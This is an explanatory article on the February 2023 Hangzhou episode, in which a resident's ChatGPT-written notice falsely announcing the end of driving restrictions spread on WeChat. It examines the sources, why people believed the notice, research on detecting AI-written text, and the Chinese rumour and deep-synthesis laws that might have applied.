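# The fake ChatGPT-written notice on Hangzhou's traffic restrictions, February 2023

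## What happened in Hangzhou in February 2023?

On Thursday 16 February 2023 a screenshot spread among residents of Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. It showed a text in official-sounding Chinese stating that the city would scrap its licence-plate driving restrictions on 1 March. The city had made no such decision. A resident had asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, to write the text and had posted it in a neighbourhood chat group. Other people then passed it on as real. By the next afternoon a local radio station had traced the text to its source, the resident had apologised and the police were looking into the matter.

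The text did no lasting damage that anyone has reported, but it drew attention because ChatGPT had written it. In *ChatGPT Gold Rush*, an article for the magazine The World of Chinese, Wang (2023) called it the first time ChatGPT had produced a notorious fake news article in China.

### ChatGPT and WeChat in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by February it was a craze in China. Investors were buying shares in any company that looked like a Chinese counterpart. Reuters reported in *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023) that shares in the Beijing company Haitian Ruisheng had risen 217% since the start of the year, and that state media cautioned against the rush on 9 February. Zhang (2023) reported in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, a round-up for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that every major technology company in the country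 was working on a chatbot. Many people in Hangzhou had therefore probably heard of ChatGPT, but far fewer can have used it.

OpenAI did not support users in mainland China or Hong Kong. It refused Chinese phone numbers at registration, as Wang explained, so people bought foreign SIM cards. When the Chinese authorities blocked the site, users got past the block with VPNs, and sellers on the second-hand platform Xianyu began selling accounts and single queries for 1 to 10 yuan. No reporter explained how the Hangzhou resident had got access. Regulators went further just after the Hangzhou affair, telling Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT services to the public, according to IANS's *China directs local internet giants not to use ChatGPT* (2023), which drew on a report in Nikkei Asia.

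The text spread largely on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Residents of a housing compound often share a WeChat group, which is a closed chat. Moments is a separate feed in the app where users post to their own contacts. A group member can save a screenshot posted in the chat and repost it to Moments under their own name. Their contacts then get it from someone they know, but without any explanation in the surrounding messages that the screenshot left out.

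### The driving restriction

Hangzhou's driving restriction bars cars from certain roads at certain times according to the last digit of their number plate. It is meant to reduce traffic in a city with some of the most congested roads in China. The rule varies by area and by where a car comes from. In *The Rationality Assessment and Optimization of the Graded Traffic Restricted Zone*, Feng, Peng and Guo studied congestion inside the city's graded zones, distinguishing areas that restrict cars with local plates from areas that restrict cars from elsewhere. They judged the grading fairly reasonable, but found public transport slightly short or badly placed in the congested areas that restrict local cars.

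Most of the limits were not in force in mid-February 2023, because the city had temporarily lifted them on 20 December 2022. Ma (2023), in *Abolition of driving restrictions 'fake news' created by ChatGPT*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, added that the authorities had not officially announced when the limits would return. *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology*, from the English-language news site Sixth Tone, reported that the suspension had never covered expressways and that the city had said the limits would resume in February, depending on traffic. Both reports could be correct if the city had named a month and a condition but no day.

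Beijing had just gone through the same cycle. It suspended its own limits on 22 December 2022, mainly to help people who needed to see a doctor (China Daily, *Beijing Reopens Roads to Private Cars*, 2022). It brought them back from 13 February, with businesses at work again and schools about to reopen (China Daily, *Beijing resumes driving limits based on plates*, 2023). Hangzhou's reasons may have been similar, but Beijing's announcements don't establish that. Still, a Hangzhou driver who followed the news that week had good grounds to expect the limits back soon. The screenshot appeared three days after Beijing's limits returned, and according to its text, Hangzhou's never would. On ordinary roads, where Hangzhou's limits were already suspended, this would have made the suspension permanent.

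No published account gives the date on which Hangzhou's ordinary limits returned. The best clue is Wang's remark, in the article of 17 May 2023, that "at present" about half of all vehicles could use the city's roads on a given day. This suggests that the limits were back by then, but it is weak evidence, because the remark is in brackets, without a source, and Wang may have been describing how the rule normally works. The city also set special limits for the Asian Games that autumn, but these do not help to date the return of the ordinary ones. A Q&A on the news site Huanqiu explained how drivers of restricted cars could apply for a one-day emergency pass, at most twice per car, from 16 September.

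### From the prompt to the apology

Nearly everything known about the origin of the text comes from a single report by the radio station Voice of Zhejiang on Friday 17 February. Several outlets relayed parts of it in English, and their versions together give a fairly clear sequence of events.

A resident of a residential compound wanted to test, as Ma put it, how well ChatGPT could write a news report in Chinese, and asked it for one about the cancellation of the driving restriction. Nobody has published the exact prompt or the time the resident entered it. According to Sixth Tone, the resident documented the entire process and shared screenshots of ChatGPT's responses in a WeChat group.

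It is unclear how much the group saw. If the screenshots included the resident's request, every member could have known that a chatbot had written the text, but Sixth Tone mentioned only screenshots of the responses. Wang wrote that the resident meant to demonstrate ChatGPT to the group, but some members took the article for a real press release and forwarded it. If the chat was busy, they could easily have scrolled past the explanation and stopped at the picture. The resident may also have explained the experiment badly, or only afterwards.

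On Thursday, unsuspecting friends and neighbours reposted the screen grab outside the group, to their Moments, other groups and other platforms, Ma reported. The story spread so widely that the Hangzhou police had to respond to the "rumours", according to Sixth Tone. (Chinese police use "rumour" for any false information that people make up or spread, whether or not they used AI to write it.) Wang also wrote that the authorities eventually refuted the story. Neither Sixth Tone nor Wang quoted an official, and no text of a Hangzhou police statement has surfaced.

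Voice of Zhejiang then reported on Friday that ChatGPT was the source and that the city government had not announced any change to the policy. Ma's article, time-stamped 14:07 that day, mentions both the resident's apology and the police inquiry. The apology came well under two days after the screenshot first appeared online and almost two weeks before the supposed change on 1 March, so nobody had yet had reason to act on the false date. Hangzhou's English-language government website republished Ma's article the same day, which is the nearest thing to a public reaction from the city itself.

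### How far the text travelled

The only available figure for the episode's reach comes from Wang, who reported that a related hashtag on Weibo, a large Chinese microblogging platform, quickly gained more than 10 million reads. That figure counts reads of the hashtag, not the number of people who saw the fake text or were fooled by it.

A read count adds up views of posts under a hashtag, so one person who opens five posts can add five to the total. It excludes WeChat, where the screenshot spread early on and where private forwarding leaves no public tally. More importantly, Wang named neither the hashtag nor the days over which its reads were counted. After the radio station exposed the text as fake, the exposure became a bigger story than the notice itself. Sixth Tone described an uproar on social media over what the chatbot could do, and quoted a highly upvoted Weibo comment from someone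 who knew the text was fake: "It is really scary that it was literally written by AI". An unknown share of the 10 million reads, perhaps most of them, came from people reading about the hoax after it had been exposed.

Nobody has measured how many people saw the screenshot while they could still believe it, or how many did believe it. The most precise estimate in the reporting is Ma's statement that it appeared in the Moments of "many local residents".

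### Where the accounts differ

The outlets agree on the outline of events but disagree on several details that bear on the resident's conduct. Zhuang's *Police in China warn against ChatGPT 'rumours' and scams*, a South China Morning Post article mainly about a warning from the Beijing police, differs most from the other reports on where the resident posted the text.

| Account | What the text was | Why the resident made or shared it | Where the resident posted it | The apology |
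|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | A news report | To test ChatGPT | One WeChat group | The resident "has since apologized" |
| Sixth Tone | A "notice", though the resident had asked for a "news report" | As a joke | One WeChat group | To that group |
| Zhuang | A post resembling a city announcement | The resident found it amusing | Several groups | To members of the groups |
| Zhang | A "government notice" | Not given | Not given | Not given |
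| Wang | A news article | To demonstrate ChatGPT | One group chat | The police made the resident apologise |

Ma's version is probably the closest to the radio report, since it appeared on the same day and credits Voice of Zhejiang for the main facts. Sixth Tone also worked from the broadcaster, which it called Zhejiang People's Radio Station, and kept details that Ma left out, such as the residential compound. Where these two agree, they are the best evidence available. But the five outlets are mostly retelling one report, so they don't count as five independent sources, and an error in that report would appear in all of them.

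The disagreement over whether ChatGPT wrote a "notice" or a "news report" is mostly resolved by Sixth Tone's article, which used both words. The resident asked for a news report about a government decision, and people who saw the result without its context took it for the decision itself. This matters for judging the resident, because asking a chatbot for a news report does not obviously show an intent to forge a government document. However, the article's opening line describes a joke in which ChatGPT would "mimic a government announcement", which suggests a more deliberate imitation than the request described later.

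The motives in the table are also easier to reconcile than they look. The resident could have tested a new tool, found the result funny and shown it to the neighbours. "Joke" appears to be Sixth Tone's own description, whereas Ma reported the test as part of what the radio station had found. No outlet suggested that the resident wanted to mislead anyone, and the resident kept a record of the whole process, which a hoaxer would be unlikely to do.

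The sources disagree about how many groups the resident posted the notice to. Zhuang says several, and this claim deserves some weight. Zhuang had evidently looked at the original report, since the article quotes an apology from a screenshot published with it. But Ma and Sixth Tone, who drew on the same broadcaster, both say the resident posted to one group, and Ma says other people shared the text in more groups. Zhuang may have combined the resident's post with the later sharing. The resident probably posted to only one group.

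Accounts from the time say the resident apologised to the group or groups while the police were still making inquiries, and none mentions an order to do so. Only Wang, writing three months later and without naming a source, said that the local police made the resident apologise. The wording of the apology gives that version a little support. In Zhuang's translation, the resident wrote, "I recognise my action has inconvenienced the government," which is an odd thing to tell neighbours misled by accident, but natural if the resident had the police in mind. The police may have suggested those words, but the resident could equally have chosen them unprompted after learning that the police were asking questions.

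### The outcome

According to Wang's article of May 2023, the last known report on the case, nobody had filed criminal charges. The police could still have imposed an administrative penalty, which is a warning, a fine or a short detention without a criminal trial, but no outlet reported one. The Hangzhou police are not known to have published any finding about what the resident did or whether it broke the law.

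## Why did people believe it?

The screenshot was easier to believe because the text read like an official announcement, it appeared while Hangzhou's drivers were waiting for news about the restriction, and most people received it as a picture from someone they knew. Zhang credited the writing, which "fooled so many" because it was "ridiculously convincing". The loss of context probably mattered more, because anyone who had seen the resident's request next to ChatGPT's answer would have known that the announcement was fictional, however well written it was. But nobody surveyed the people who believed it, so any ranking of the causes is an inference.

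### The wording

Only parts of the text have appeared in English. The notice gave a start date of 1 March and, according to Sixth Tone, "three detailed reasons", which the article did not list. One sentence conceded that the restriction had reduced congestion "to a certain extent" but also inconvenienced the public. The longest surviving passage, translated in Zhang's article, describes the change as a major act by the city government to make daily outings more convenient and optimise urban transport. It ends by promising that, if citizens cooperate, traffic will be smoother and outings "even more convenient". Ma quoted what looks like a second translation of part of the same passage.

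Local governments in China often write like this, granting that the old policy had its merits, presenting the new one as a service to residents and asking for cooperation. The passage contains almost no information and promises convenience twice, which would look odd in most writing but not in a city announcement. None of the published parts names the department that made the decision, and a careful reader would have needed that name to check it.

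### How ChatGPT produced it

A language model such as ChatGPT learns from a vast body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes an answer by adding one likely word at a time. Zhang inferred from the style that ChatGPT's training text included many Chinese official documents. Official announcements tend to have a date, some reasons and a closing appeal, so ChatGPT is likely to include these when asked for a report on a policy change.

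Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* says that systems like ChatGPT have "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth of what they say". ChatGPT also could not search the web at the time. But the central falsehood came from the resident, who had asked for a report about a cancellation that had not happened. ChatGPT added the supporting detail. Without the exact prompt, nobody can tell whether the resident or ChatGPT chose the date of 1 March.

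It may seem surprising that an American chatbot followed a Chinese request so well. After the first stage of training, OpenAI used human ratings of answers to teach its models to follow instructions. An editorial comment in Zhang's article describes this second stage as "exclusively in English", which is too strong. The article reproduces a post of 13 February 2023 about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Leike wrote that the company had "almost exclusively trained on English" and that its models had still learned to follow instructions in other languages. "We still don't know why," he added. Even a few examples in other languages might have helped. In any case, ChatGPT's command of official Chinese probably came from the first stage, and the second taught the model to use it on request.

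### The wrong year

According to the text, the restriction had been in force since 2006. Feng and colleagues date it from 2011, when Hangzhou began to limit cars by the last digit of their plates inside its ring of elevated expressways. They also describe later versions from May 2014 and March 2021, and they cite a 2012 article on the city's experience with peak-hour limits, which fits a 2011 start. The year in the screenshot was therefore very probably five years too early. The model had produced a plausible year to complete the sentence.

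Nobody could have consulted Feng and colleagues' 2024 study at the time, but the date was not obscure. A long memory or a search for old news reports would probably have been enough to spot this error, although Xie Lianjie, a Beijing lawyer quoted by Sixth Tone, thought it took "some professional knowledge" to tell whether ChatGPT's information was true.

Few people would have bothered to check when the rule began. Drivers who wanted to know about 1 March had no reason to care, and any who spotted the mistake could have blamed a careless clerk. Checking the city's own channels was more reliable, because the city had announced nothing, but a reader who found nothing there on Thursday might have assumed that the website was slow to update. The supposed change was also two weeks away, so forwarding the picture seemed to carry little risk.

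A subtler clue was that none of the published passages mentions that the city had already suspended most of the limits. A real announcement in February 2023 would almost certainly have had to address the suspension. ChatGPT's information ended in 2021, according to 何 in *NewsGuarad團隊發布測試報告*, a Chinese-language article about a test of the chatbot, so it had no information about the suspension unless the resident mentioned it in the prompt.

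### The timing

The suspension of the traffic limits made the claim easier to believe. Drivers were waiting to hear when the limits would return, and the screenshot looked like that announcement. A permanent end went further than they had reason to expect, but it seemed possible because the city had already changed the rule more than once.

The story was also good news for many people. Feng and colleagues cite a local institute's estimate that about 1.7 million vehicles a day used the roads in the restricted area after the pandemic. Drivers with "regional" plates, which carry fewer driving rights, had more to gain than others. The city had allotted about 499,000 of these plates by mid-2021. Under the 2021 rules, cars with them could not enter the inner zones during weekday rush hours, whatever the plate's last digit. These drivers may well have wanted the story to be true, though no one has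 tested whether they were quicker to believe or share it.

The timing made the claim seem possible, as it would have for any rumour about the restriction, even a single typed sentence. But people also had to believe that the picture showed a real announcement.

### The screenshot

The request to ChatGPT showed that the answer was a demonstration, but a picture of the answer alone left the request out. People who received the picture could not click through to a source or see who had first posted it. The published accounts don't establish whether the picture showed any of ChatGPT's interface, but most people in Hangzhou had never used the site and might not have recognised it.

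With no source to check, readers relied on the person who had forwarded the picture, and a neighbour has no obvious motive to lie about driving rules. Someone who saw the picture in three contacts' feeds could also have taken them as three separate confirmations, although every copy came from the same chat.

The resident apologized in the chat where the text had started, so people who had seen the picture elsewhere had to wait for the radio report to learn that the notice was fake.

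The screenshot may not deserve most of the blame. If The World of Chinese is right that the text also fooled some members of the original group, its style and timing convinced even people who could have scrolled up to the explanation. Still, they and everyone who received the screenshot later might have understood if it had shown the request along with the answer.

### How much did the AI matter?

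Anyone who knew the style of official notices could have written the same text in half an hour, or faster by changing a few lines of a genuine city notice. ChatGPT produced fluent official Chinese from one request, with no need for that skill or a notice to copy, but for a single fake announcement this saved only a modest amount of work.

ChatGPT made a bigger difference to who would produce such a text, and why. Faking an official announcement by hand takes enough deliberate work that people rarely do it unless they mean to fool someone. The resident, who apparently had no wish to deceive anyone, made a convincing fake while trying out the chatbot.

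Researchers had already warned that ChatGPT could be deliberately misused. *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) reported a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In January 2023, its staff prompted ChatGPT with 100 false narratives and got false or misleading text for 80 of them. 何 explained that the testers had drawn the narratives from a catalogue of 1,131 false claims. They asked ChatGPT to write in various styles, such as that of a conspiracy theorist or a state news outlet. ChatGPT refused some requests, including one about Barack Obama's birthplace, and some of the false texts took at least five attempts.

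NewsGuard repeated the test in March with GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023) reported that GPT-4 produced false narratives more often and more persuasively than the earlier model, and the site News Literacy Matters gave its score as 100 out of 100. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these figures don't describe its current ones.

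Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, predicted that ChatGPT would become the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation that the internet had seen, according to The New York Times' *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (2023). NewsGuard's test supports a narrower claim. It measured what ChatGPT would write on request, not whether people would believe or share the results. The Hangzhou notice spread entirely through people sharing it. The test also concentrated on subjects such as vaccines and school shootings, which ChatGPT might refuse to write about. A news item about driving limits looks harmless, so ChatGPT probably didn't refuse the resident's request.

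### Could readers have recognised AI writing?

The experiment closest to the Hangzhou case suggests that an expert could have recognised the notice as machine-written. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 native speakers of various languages, all experienced with language models, could tell human writing from machine writing. In the part that used Chinese government reports, a postdoctoral researcher studied some labelled samples and then judged 500 sets of three texts, each with one human text and two machine texts. The researcher picked out the human text 97.2% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Across the whole study, human writers used more concrete figures, names and dates, while the machine text was more generic and formulaic. The surviving passage from Hangzhou fits the description of the machine text well.

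But Hangzhou's readers had a single text with nothing to compare it to, no labelled samples and no reason to suspect a machine had written it. Wang and colleagues sought the upper limit of human ability, and most people fall far below it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed readers 60 English articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles, but also 51.7% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only 4% of the human ones.

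Nine readers is a tiny sample, but the gap is very large. General education seems a poor substitute for this kind of experience. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which university lecturers recognised only 57% of AI-written academic texts. Practice helps somewhat. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who had to pick the AI-written text from a pair were right 55.4% of the time without feedback and 65.1% with it. Very few people in Hangzhou can have had much practice by February 2023.

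*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, in which 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments. They used sliders to rate whether a news fragment came from a human or a machine and, separately, whether it was legitimate or fake. The ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the judgments were spread evenly, fewer than 50 of them concerned human writing, which is too few to show that people can't tell the difference. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It reports that each person judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

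The two separate sliders were a good idea, though, because who wrote a text and whether it is true are different questions. A city official could use a chatbot to draft a genuine announcement, and a person can write a false one. Zhou Baohua, vice dean of the School of Journalism at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a related point to the fact-checking team of the Chinese news outlet The Paper, in an article published two days before the Hangzhou screenshot spread. According to Zhang, Zhou argued that identifying AI-written text would not be enough to prevent a flood of false information, and that the public also had to understand how the information environment was changing and be able to tell good outlets from bad ones.

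Zhou's advice would have worked in Hangzhou even for readers with no skill at spotting AI, who only had to ask which office had made the announcement and where it had published it. But the picture came with only a friend's name and no outlet to judge, so readers would have had to treat the missing source as a warning. Loth and colleagues doubt that readers can do this and favour technical records of origin, which software attaches to content when someone creates it. A screenshot, however, is a new image and would normally lose such a record. Cropping can also remove the kind of visible label that Chinese rules now require.

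## What law applied to the resident?

The Public Security Administration Punishments Law fit best. It let police briefly detain or fine anyone who intentionally disturbed public order by spreading rumours, but the known facts don't show that the resident intended to disturb public order. The offences in the Criminal Law fit less well, and new rules on AI-generated content, then five weeks old, probably did not apply to a foreign chatbot.

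### The rumour clause

The Punishments Law deals with acts that disturb public order but are too minor to be crimes. The police investigate these cases and decide the penalties outside the criminal courts, according to *NPC Calendar* (2025) by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's national legislature. They can detain someone for up to 15 days, or 20 for several offences.

The law in force in February 2023 dated from 2005, with amendments that took effect in 2013, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 25 of the original law, as translated by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China in *Public Security Administration Punishment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2005), allowed police to detain a person for 5 to 10 days for "intentionally disturbing public order by spreading rumors", and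 to add a fine of up to 500 yuan, then about 70 US dollars. In relatively minor cases, the penalty was either detention for up to 5 days or a fine of up to 500 yuan. The Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020), published after the 2013 amendments, describes article 25 in similar terms, including the requirement of intent.

The clause also mentions false reports of dangers and epidemics, but it does not limit rumours to those subjects, so a false story about driving rules could qualify. Whether this one disturbed public order is debatable. It confused many people, but nobody is known to have acted on it.

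### Forging an official document

Article 52 of the same law set heavier penalties for forging the official documents or seals of a government department. Police could impose 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, or 5 to 10 days and up to 500 yuan in minor cases. Article 280 of the Criminal Law also makes forging state documents an offence.

Neither fits well. No account mentions a letterhead, seal or document number, and a screenshot of a chatbot's reply would not have one unless somebody added it. Even if the resident meant ChatGPT to mimic an announcement, as Sixth Tone suggested, copying the style of an announcement is very different from forging a particular document.

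### False reports of disasters and emergencies

Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law, which some English sources call 291a, punishes certain kinds of false information with up to seven years in prison. Lawmakers added the relevant clause in an amendment that took effect on 1 November 2015, as Human Rights Watch's *China* (2015) reported. The clause covers "hazards, epidemics, disasters, and situations involving police", as quoted in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In China, harsh penalties for 'false news' make it harder for reporters* (2015). The false information must also cause "serious social disorder".

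The Hangzhou text almost certainly fell outside article 291-1, however many people believed it, because a change to driving limits is not a hazard, an epidemic or a disaster, and does not belong under "situations involving police". That phrase refers to incidents that call for a police response, so it does not cover driving limits merely because traffic police enforce them. Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), a translation of the revised Punishments Law, uses "police emergencies" in a similar list.

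### Picking quarrels and provoking trouble

Article 293 of the Criminal Law is much more flexible. The University of Cologne's *Picking quarrels* lists the four kinds of conduct it covers: attacking people, chasing or berating them, taking or destroying property, and making a commotion that causes serious disorder in a public place. The maximum sentence is normally five years, or ten for people who repeatedly incite others to disrupt social order.

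These offences do not obviously include a post in a chat group, but an interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecuting body applies the fourth kind to false information spread online. It took effect on 10 September 2013 and is still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2013). In the translation in Radio Free Asia's *Confusion Surrounds Criminal Charges Against Pu Zhiqiang*, anyone who fabricates false information and spreads it online, "causing serious harm to public order", commits this offence. The human rights group Dui Hua concluded that the interpretation seemed to treat online space as a public space in its own right, which certain acts could throw into disorder.

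Legal scholars disagree about how broadly the offence can be applied. In The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news*, Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, said "it's not as vague as everybody says", pointing out that a conviction requires one of the four conditions. After reading hundreds of verdicts, Luo concluded in *Picking Quarrels* that prosecutors could bring the charge against almost anyone living in China.

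Clarke and Luo disagree less than they seem to. Clarke was describing the text of the law, while Luo was describing how officials use it. Clarke added that the authorities had often used the charge against people who posted true news or critical opinions. The verdicts Luo studied were all convictions, so they show how broadly courts will apply the offence but are little evidence of how often police drop a case.

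Under the wording of the law, the Hangzhou case is weak. No one reported serious disorder in the city, and *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案*, a Chinese law article on the criminal treatment of online rumours, argues that courts should not treat spreading a rumour online as a crime at all unless it causes disorder in the physical world. In practice, a harmless subject did not guarantee safety. The University of Cologne's page mentions a video creator who went to prison over a pretend fight against imaginary opponents. Less than three months after the Hangzhou affair, police in Gansu province held a man on this charge over a ChatGPT-written story about a fatal train crash.

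The police also had a milder option that did not require a prosecutor. Under Article 26 of the Punishments Law, "other provocative acts" carried 5 to 10 days' detention, or 10 to 15 days in more serious cases.

### The deep synthesis rules

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using generative algorithms to make text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and two ministries issued rules on it that took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) expressly includes question-and-answer dialogues and other generated writing, though people often describe the provisions as rules on deepfakes.

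Article 6 forbids providers and users from producing, publishing or transmitting "fake news information" with a deep synthesis service. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, as the Library of Congress notes, bans fake news that disturbs economic or social order. Article 6 has no such condition and does not mention intent. Taken by itself, it is the rule the resident most clearly broke, by asking a chatbot for a news report about a decision that nobody had made.

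The first of two obstacles to applying the deep synthesis rules to the resident is territorial. Article 2 of the official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), defines a deep synthesis service as one provided within the People's Republic of China. AGORA's English copy lacks those words, but China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) confirms the limit. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a resident who reached it through a VPN was probably not using a "deep synthesis service" in the legal sense.

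A week after the screenshot spread, 段, 蔡 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, suggested in *从 ChatGPT看生成式 AI的合规挑战与应对* that OpenAI might count as a "technical supporter", and that a company running its own service on OpenAI's technology might count as the provider. It is not known how the resident reached ChatGPT. If the resident used a Chinese website or reseller that passed questions to it, the rules might still have applied.

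The second obstacle is that the rules contain no penalty of their own for users. Article 22 refers violations of public security to the police and crimes to the criminal process. An officer who relied on article 6 would still have had to apply the Punishments Law, which requires intent.

Most of the duties fall on providers. They must verify users' real identities, check both prompts and outputs, keep logs and correct rumours made with their services. They must also put a conspicuous label on text from chatbots and writing tools if it might mislead the public, and nobody may remove the label. A Chinese provider that followed these rules would have labelled the driving notice as machine-made, but OpenAI was not running its service to comply with them.

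### Did the resident intend to deceive?

The resident had asked for the story and knew it was false, but article 25 also required the person to disturb public order intentionally. Someone who shows neighbours a chatbot's false answer as an example of what the chatbot can do is telling them the truth about it. Ma's account of a test and the resident's record of the whole process both fit the view that the resident was doing this.

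The joke is harder to assess because no outlet published the message that accompanied the screenshot, which would probably show what the resident intended. The joke was harmless if the resident was just amused by ChatGPT's imitation of official prose, but if the aim was to fool neighbours, police could reasonably have called the confusion intentional. The resident may also have realised that some people would take the picture seriously and posted it anyway. Article 25 does not define intention, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether that would count.

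Police do not always give much weight to intent, as a better-known case shows. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned a WeChat group of medical school classmates about what turned out to be COVID-19. The Library of Congress cites a Chinese law professor who argued that, even if the warning was not exactly accurate, it was not a rumour and Li did not intend to spread one. That defence would be weaker for the Hangzhou resident, who also posted in a closed group but knew the text was false.

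### Were the people who forwarded it liable?

The picture became a rumour when people passed it on as real news, which the resident is not known to have done. Anyone who reposted it was also spreading false information, and article 25 made no exception for people who had not written the text. Their defence was that they believed it. Ma called them "unsuspecting", and a person who forwards what looks like useful traffic news does not intend to cause a disturbance.

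The criminal offence of spreading false emergency reports likewise covers people who know that information is fake and still spread it, according to Cao (2020) in *Action taken to curb false rumors*. The Chinese law article on online rumours argues for requiring actual knowledge, which would protect someone who merely ought to have been suspicious. It also argues that courts should not readily convict people for repeating a rumour after it has been exposed, because by then it does no real harm. This would apply to many of those who shared the Hangzhou screenshot after the radio report.

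The person at most legal risk would have been a group member who understood the demonstration and then reposted the picture as genuine. No account identifies such a person, and there may not have been one. The demonstration could have become a citywide rumour through a chain of people who each had an innocent explanation for sharing it.

### Why there may have been no charge

The police gave no reasons for the outcome, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest explanation is that they found no intent and therefore no violation. An inquiry alone is weak evidence of a violation, since article 78 of the Punishments Law required police to investigate once they had accepted a report of a suspected violation.

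The police could also have found a violation without imposing a penalty. Under article 19, they had to reduce or waive the penalty if the effects were "extremely minor", if the person came forward and told the truth, or if the person acted to lessen the harm and obtained the victim's forgiveness. An apology helps show an effort to lessen the harm, but a false story about traffic has no obvious victim who could forgive the person.

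A third possibility is that police reprimanded the resident informally. After the outcry over Li, Wuhan police reportedly said that they had only "educated and criticized" eight people, without a formal penalty, because their acts were especially minor. If police made the Hangzhou resident apologise, as The World of Chinese reported, they may have handled the matter in the same way. The legal basis for this is weak. Article 10 listed four main penalties (warnings, fines, detention and the loss of licences), and an apology was not among them. The law provided for apologies only in article 117, which required them from police who had violated someone's rights. A law professor cited by the Library of Congress argued that police could not substitute a reprimand for a proper penalty decision. But the Supreme People's Court appears to have held that people cannot challenge a police reprimand in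 court, because it is not a penalty.

In February 2023, Sixth Tone reported that some Chinese lawyers worried a lack of regulations would make it difficult to hold people accountable for false text written by AI. The Hangzhou case does not support this concern, because a radio station found the source within a day and the central falsehood came from a person's request. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told The China Project that the man in Gansu would have been in the same trouble if he had invented his story without AI, because such content had always been illegal.

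The lawyers' worry is more justified when a chatbot supplies a falsehood that nobody asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question and shares its wrong answer does not intend to spread a rumour, and a foreign developer may be beyond the reach of the law. The Hangzhou text gave the wrong start year for the driving limits, a small example of such a falsehood, which the resident may never have noticed.

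### The same act under today's law

A revised Punishments Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to NPC Observer, it adds around 30 offences and raises fines throughout. The rumour clause is now in article 29.

| | Article 25 (February 2023) | Article 29 (since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "intentionally disturbing public order by spreading rumors" or by other means | "Deliberately spreading rumors" or otherwise intentionally disturbing public order |
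| Ordinary cases | 5 to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 500 yuan | 5 to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Minor cases | Up to 5 days' detention or a fine of up to 500 yuan | Up to 5 days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |

Intent was already part of the old clause, but the new wording attaches it directly to spreading rumours. This should help people who forward something they believe, since it is hard to spread a rumour deliberately without knowing it is one. The change helps the resident less, because someone who knew the text was false would still have to show that posting it was a demonstration of ChatGPT.

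If the police found a violation, the resident would have a better chance of leniency now. Under article 20, "minor" circumstances are enough for a lighter penalty or none, whereas the old law required "extremely minor" effects. Voluntarily reducing the harm now counts even without the victim's forgiveness, so a prompt apology and correction could be enough. Even a fine or a short detention would have less lasting effect, because police must seal the records of such penalties (Cao, 2025, *Amended law requires records of minor offenses to be sealed*).

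The choice of chatbot could matter more than the new wording. If a resident tried the same experiment today with a Chinese chatbot, the deep synthesis rules' ban on fake news would clearly apply, because the service would be provided within China. Any detention or fine would still have to be based on the Punishments Law.

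## Did the episode change how China polices AI-made rumours?

The episode probably didn't change much. China's police and internet regulator have put a lot of effort into policing AI-made rumours since February 2023, but the first known police warning almost certainly came before anyone had publicly linked the Hangzhou text to ChatGPT. The regulator's later rules, and its published reasons for them, don't mention the episode. Officials may still have had it in mind, since it was well known.

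### The Beijing warning

In February 2023 the Beijing police said on WeChat that ChatGPT was fun but warned that "villains" might use it to commit crimes and spread rumours. Zhuang described the warning and the Hangzhou notice in the same article, so readers could easily assume that one was a reaction to the other.

The dates make that unlikely. Rediff (2023), an Indian news site, gave only the month of the warning, but Zhuang wrote that the Beijing police issued it "on Thursday" and that the Hangzhou report came out "on Friday", which was 17 February. Reporters normally give a weekday without a date only for events in the last few days, so the Thursday was almost certainly 16 February. If it was 23 February, Zhuang would have been writing "on Friday" about a report nearly a week old. The police also gave no examples of ChatGPT rumours, which would be odd a week after the Hangzhou story had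 become national news.

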